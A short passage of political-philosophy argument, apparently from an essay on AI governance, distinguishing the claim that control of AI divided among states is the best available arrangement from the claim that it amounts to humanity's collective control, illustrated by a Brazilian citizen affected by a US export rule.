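Defenders of separate states often confuse the claim that divided control of AI is better than the available alternatives with the claim that it is humanity's control. The arguments about tyranny and experiment support only the first claim, since someone could accept them all and still deny that humanity decides anything together.

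The no-demos argument counts against the second conclusion. If there is no global people that can make a common decision, then humanity doesn't control AI in the sense of deciding about it collectively, however well each state governs. Only the argument about keeping humans in charge supports the claim that national controls add up to humanity's control, and only on the weakest reading of "control".

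The difference matters to anyone harmed by a decision. If divided control were already humanity's control, a Brazilian who complained that she had no say in an American export rule would be confused about who had decided. But if divided control is only the best arrangement available, she has lost something real, and the US government can't answer her by referring her to her own government, which didn't make the rule.
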